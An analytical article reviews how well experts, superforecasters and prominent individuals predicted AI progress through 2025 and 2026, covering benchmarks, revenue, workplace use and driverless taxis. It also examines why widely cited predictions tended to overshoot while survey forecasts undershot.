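The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. The panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The writer Benjamin Todd joined in August 2025 and reviewed several of the panel's forecasts this October. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast of 23% for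 the end of 2026 was also well above average. The score was 53% at the end of 2025.

Whether AI progressed faster than expected depends a great deal on whose expectations one uses. On FrontierMath, AI Digest's volunteers, who were newsletter readers, did better than the invited experts. The volunteers correctly forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025. Most of the expert panel, answering months later, expected a lower score for the end of 2026.

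Forecasts of practical effects were mostly too low as well. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

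Todd's review has the same early-settlement bias as an unfinished record of bets, because a forecast for December that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year ends. Todd forecast $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and thinks that may be too high. Still, the benchmark misses are too large for this bias to explain. AI passed Todd's FrontierMath forecast a year early, and most of the panel had forecast lower scores than he did.

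The panel's more recent forecasts also look slow. In April and May, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

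One forecaster's list shows in more detail where AI is ahead. In August, Planned Obsolescence scored ten predictions its author, Ajeya Cotra, had made in January. For each of five subjects, she had chosen one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave it about a 20% chance of doing.

| Subject | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
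| Mathematics | Done: several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad | Done in spirit: results good enough for a top journal, though AI might not write them up well |
| Playing games | Done: finished a Pokémon game | Not done: match a top player at a newer card game |
| Making games | Probably possible | Not done |
| Video | Close | Not done, but possible this year |
| Organizing events | Unclear: a child's birthday party | Far off: a wedding with 100 guests |

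AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics and roughly on schedule in video and events. Overall, she thought it was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That is partly an impression, since her stated probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year, and AI had three or four by August on a generous count. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. The wedding task, for example, is mostly emails and bookings, so it needs no robot, but it is difficult because it takes reliability and judgment over weeks of dealing with other people.

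### Why famous predictions were too optimistic

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of her yearly review of notable predictions, gives the opposite result. She judges twelve predictions about 2025. By my count, nine overestimated AI and one underestimated it. The underestimate was Taylor's own guess that models might solve a certain word puzzle but would probably still fail at a similar task that people find easy. Of the other two, Marcus's forecast about the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage was correct, and one about training methods was partly correct.

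Some of the nine were far off. One person on X predicted that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. Others were wrong mainly about timing. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which was off by only about eight months. The researchers who said 2054 were much further off, but no list of bold predictions for 2025 would have included them.

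Taylor notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will be impressive. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 1,000 people forecast a benchmark score. Their forecasts form a bell curve centered on 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the actual score is 40%. About three-quarters of the forecasts are too low. But if people repeat only the forecasts above 60%, because the others aren't surprising enough, someone collecting predictions will find about 23, all of them too high.

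The typical forecaster could therefore underestimate AI even though the typical famous prediction overestimated it. The subjects of the predictions matter too, since several of Taylor's were about AGI or mass replacement of workers, while the tournament's AI questions were mostly about test scores. A convenience sample of twelve predictions isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

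The same selection affects public arguments about who was right, because skeptics can cite many failed predictions by company founders while optimists cite the many surprises in surveys of researchers. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Individual predictions varied in accuracy. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was roughly right. The entrepreneur Emad Mostaque predicted that by 2026 AI would probably do any job on a screen better, faster and cheaper than a person. AI's trouble organizing a wedding is evidence against that prediction.

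### Early on tests, but not late everywhere else

The larger sets broadly confirm the first part of the pattern in the bets. In Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament and the expert panel, AI did better on mathematics and other tests than most forecasters expected. The exception is AI Digest's group, whose members were unusually optimistic to begin with and got the benchmarks about right.

The larger sets of forecasts don't confirm that AI's real-world effects arrive later than predicted. AI revenue grew much faster than even AI Digest's optimists predicted, and workers used AI more than most of the panel had expected. Public concern about AI rose less than expected. Large effects on employment and GDP haven't appeared, but most forecasters hadn't predicted them, so calling them late would be misleading.

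The bets on real-world use divide in a similar way, between AI revenue and driverless cars. AI sales may grow more like benchmark scores than like a driverless taxi service, because a company can sell a better model to millions of people on the day it comes out, while driverless cars have to be manufactured and cities have to allow them.

None of the scored questions here covers cars, but the panel also forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2027. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert forecast was 7.3%, which requires the share to triple every year for three years. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, expected it only to double each year and forecast 2.2%. He thinks other forecasters assumed that better AI would quickly put more cars on the road, and gave too little weight to regulation and the work of expanding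 from city to city. If his forecast is closer, the panel will have overestimated the growth of driverless taxis, even though it underestimated AI progress in mathematics.

Another of the panel's questions shows that it can be hard to tell a capability from an effect. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. But a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Mayland noticed this rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. He will almost certainly be right, even though OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in 2026. Someone compiling results who looked only at the one for 2027 would record slow progress in mathematics, when the prize rules caused the delay.

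### People who err in both directions

In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. This is evidence against treating "skeptic" and "optimist" as two kinds of forecaster, since one kind should then have done consistently better during a period of fast progress.

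This is partly because a late date can come from two different beliefs. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. Others expect them to rise quickly but think they are a poor guide to when AI will be able to do whole jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-founder at Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view could consistently take the optimist's side in a bet on a mathematics test and the skeptic's side in a bet on unemployment.

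The forecasters best known for expecting rapid progress also made mistakes in both directions. Three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their 2025 results finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They did well on Cybench, where AI progressed faster than most people expected, and on public concern, which moved more slowly. Their worst results came from expecting too much on SWE-Bench Verified and RE-Bench. A strong general lean toward optimism would have helped on Cybench and hurt on the other three questions.

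Superforecasters are probably the best evidence that people don't stay skeptics or optimists. In 2022 they were far more skeptical about AI than experts were. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, though they started lower and remained slightly below them. The 2022 and 2026 studies didn't have exactly the same participants, so some of the change may come from who took part. Superforecasters also disagree a lot among themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of them predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench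 Pro, well above the group's median.

These changes haven't brought the most distant forecasts much closer. The panel's median expert now expects a majority of the panel to agree by 2050 that AGI exists, if that happens this century at all. That is 24 years away, the same interval that researchers in the 2023 survey gave for human-level AI, though the survey used a different definition.
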